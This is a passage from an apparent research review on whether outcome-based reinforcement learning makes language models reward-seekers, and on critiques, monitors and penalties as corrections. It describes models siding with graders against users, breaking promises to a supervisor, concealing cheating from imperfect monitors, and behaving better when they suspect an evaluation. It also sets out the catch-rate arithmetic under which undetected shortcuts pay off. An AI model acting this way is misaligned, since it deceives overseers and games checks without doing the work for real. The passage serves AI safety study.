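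Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. The opposing preference must also be described, because in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred what the others wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must approve of the law, and wrote comprehensions.

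To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tried it on a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to game its rewards. That version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

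The main experiment used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which trained for capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, developers and a fictional European law. Preferences changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, so the training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority.

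The next experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't complete the task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
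| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. Both beliefs lowered the early version's rate well below its starting point, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave similar results.

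This result may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it during a training course by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so the null result doesn't refute the original, but it counts against assuming that any outcome training produces reward-seeking. Of the models Redwood trained to game rewards, the one based on Kimi K2.5 also shifted much less than the one based on gpt-oss-120b.

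Gaming and reward-seeking are separate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), a post on the same experiments, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. It could do this from habit, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeker, by contrast, may behave well as long as it thinks the grader rewards good behaviour.

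### A critique as news about the grader

Suppose a critic objects to the lookup table in the working-days function. An agent that aims for a correct count learns what is wrong with the function, and a reward-seeker learns this and also that the critic reads the code. Both will probably stop writing lookup tables while the reviews continue, but the reward-seeker has a reason to avoid them only if it expects a similar critic next time.

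The late o3 broke promises less often. If critiques had produced that improvement, they would have looked like an excellent correction, even though a different belief about the grader would have reversed it. Højmark and colleagues similarly worry that safety training in general may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings without changing its preferences.

Some ways of training on critiques may be more likely than others to teach an agent to behave well only when it expects to be checked. RLTF-FM trains the agent to predict the critic's words, which could teach it to recognise bad work but also gives it direct practice at anticipating a grader. Self-distillation trains the agent to act without the critique in its prompt, so the new behaviour doesn't depend on a reminder, though it may still depend on signs in the training environment that somebody is checking.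 None of the experiments on these methods changed the agent's beliefs about the critic after training, so they don't show whether it learned to recognise bad work or to anticipate a grader.

The content of the critique might also matter. "Reviewers reject stored answers" describes the grader, while "the payroll office will use this function on next year's dates" describes the purpose of the work. The second seems more likely to help on a task with no reviewer, but this is a guess. An agent that already tries to satisfy its grader could take both as hints about what will score well.

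### Which habits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be any feature of the model's attempts, such as writing lookup tables or reasoning about the grader. Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested the framework on several models and training set-ups. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. This could explain why training would favour a habit as general as pleasing the grader, even though a trick for one kind of task is easier to find.

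The underlying idea is that a trait spreads when the attempts that show it score better than the attempts they compete with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a separate work that borrows from population genetics, puts a simple version of this into one line. In each batch of GRPO training, the log-weight of a behaviour changes by

learning constant × share of attempts showing the behaviour × their average advantage.

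Reinforcement learning doesn't change how often a behaviour occurs if the behaviour has no advantage under the reward, however common it is. The report predicted the effects of training from the behaviours' frequencies beforehand and their advantages. This was more accurate than using the frequencies alone.

Training in varied environments can strengthen a general habit of studying the grader faster than any single shortcut. In an invented example, 5% of attempts in one environment use a shortcut that works only there, and 2% begin by working out what the grader checks. If both have an average advantage of 1, the shortcut gains 0.05 per batch and the general habit gains 0.02, leaving out the learning constant. If the same number of attempts is split evenly among ten environments, each with its own shortcut, then each shortcut appears in 5% of a tenth of the attempts, or 0.5% overall, and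 gains 0.005. The general habit still appears in 2% of all attempts and gains 0.02, four times as much as any single shortcut.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking reasoning is at the start, the more variety it needs to win. The boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot of initial frequency and variety.

This seems to conflict with MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that more varied safety training was a remedy. But by the same arithmetic, variety also favours honest general habits, such as reading the task description and doing what it asks, over narrow ones. Honesty and grader-pleasing lead to different actions mostly on tasks with a faulty check, so attempts at those tasks mostly determine which habit gains more. Where the check is sound, both habits earn the same reward, and training can't separate them. Adding critiques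 to many more kinds of task would therefore help most if the critics correctly judged the attempts that the verifier got wrong.

### Rules that the monitor only sometimes enforces

A monitor that misses some violations creates a more direct problem. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

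Suppose a successful attempt earns 1, a failure earns 0, and a shortcut that the monitor catches earns −1. A shortcut that the monitor misses always counts as a success. If the monitor catches a fraction d of shortcuts, the expected reward of taking one is (1 − d) − d, or 1 − 2d. An honest attempt's expected reward is its chance of success.

| Shortcuts caught | Expected reward of a shortcut | Better when honest work succeeds 30% of the time? | Better when honest work succeeds 80% of the time? |
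|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0 | No | No |
| 20% | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| 5% | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

For honest work to earn more reward on average than shortcuts, the monitor has to catch more than 35% of shortcuts on the harder task and more than 10% on the easier one. A critique that helps honest work succeed therefore lowers the share of shortcuts the monitor has to catch. Developers could increase the penalty instead, but then each honest attempt that the monitor flags by mistake would lose more reward too.

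Baum is mainly concerned with what the agent learns about the rule. When breaking the rule yields more reward on average, training can favour treating it as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what the developers want. Training can also favour motivated reasoning, which arrives at a convenient justification, even if the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. More training may then make things worse. If the catch rate on the harder task falls from 50% to 20% as the agent learns, a penalty that used to deter the shortcut no longer does.

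Baum argues that separate alignment training may not fix this, because an agent that can distinguish it from ordinary task training can learn to follow the rules only during alignment training. The argument is about incentives and doesn't show how often real training produces such agents, but it is consistent with the behavior of the Anthropic model that did well in conversations and badly as an agent.

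*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show what happens after developers add a penalty. In its example, the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 10% of concealed cheating. The agent ends up working honestly on tasks it can solve and concealing its cheating on tasks it can't. Developers can change the second result by rewarding the agent for reporting that a task is unsolvable, but the reward has to be high, at least 0.87 in the example. That threshold makes sense if undetected cheating is worth about 1, because concealed cheating would then be worth about 0.9 on average. With three independent monitors, the threshold falls to 0.70. The calculation assumes that the agent knows which tasks it can solve.

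Penalties can still work when the monitor remains accurate. In *hacktrace*, Qwen3-14B trained without a penalty cheated in 95.9% of its passing attempts. With a strong penalty from a monitor that scored code as the model wrote it, the model cheated in 4.0% of its passing attempts, and 37.6% of all attempts passed honestly. These figures come from problems held out of training, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular problems. But the held-out problems came from the same kind of environment, where it is hard to tell an agent that does the task as intended from one that only avoids a particular shortcut.

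### Grounds for optimism

The strongest reason to doubt these worries is that the newest models game much less on some tests. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. Such a fall would be surprising if outcome training steadily made models worse.

However, GPT-6 Astra also mentioned in 41% to 51% of samples that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also misbehaved less and talked more about being evaluated. A model could score well on these tests because it does its work as intended or because it behaves well when it suspects a test.

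Better evidence comes from experiments that train good behaviour in one area and measure it in another. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of training without these conversations. The model trained with them did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did statistically significantly better on 30 evaluations and significantly worse on three.

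Even when all the added conversations were about health, the resulting model gamed programming tasks less and was less deceptive in its written reasoning. Nobody had rewarded it for leaving tests alone, so training against that specific shortcut can't explain the improvement. Another model, trained on the full range of conversations, kept more of its good behaviour when the researchers later trained it to give bad medical answers. This comes close to directly testing whether a correction lasts, although Jagadeesh and colleagues say that further work must isolate the cause.

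The reward in these experiments came from scoring conversations against written criteria, so the results are stronger evidence for choosing training situations well than for using critiques. They also can't rule out that the model learned what many kinds of graders tend to like. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with the open model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

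Targeted corrections can also have effects beyond their targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods and data to address ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the problems they targeted and also improved results on benchmarks that the systems had not trained on.

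Explaining why a behaviour is wrong should arguably also generalise better than penalising it. An agent penalised for using lookup tables has to work out what was wrong with them. If it is told that the function must work for dates nobody has tested, it also has a reason not to overwrite the tests, even though the critic may never have seen it do that. CAFT's results give this argument some support, since training on explanations of mistakes improved agents' success more than training on corrected actions in the same format. Inoculation prompting supports it less directly, because a few words about what was allowed changed how cheating generalised although the reward stayed the same.

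That last example can be read another way. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that inoculation might strengthen reward-seeking and merely tie it to the environments where developers use the prompt. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a more hopeful account, in which reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour. It says that it is far from certain any of them will arise, partly because inoculation can let better motives earn nearly as much reward.

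The closest test of training on reasons is a 2025 study of deliberative alignment by OpenAI and Apollo Research. This method teaches a model to read written principles and reason about them before it acts. It greatly reduced covert misbehaviour in controlled tests but did not eliminate it. According to Højmark and colleagues, it also generalised significantly worse when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. If that holds for critiques, the same critique could produce a lasting correction early in training but a much weaker one later, once the model has learned to think about who is scoring it.
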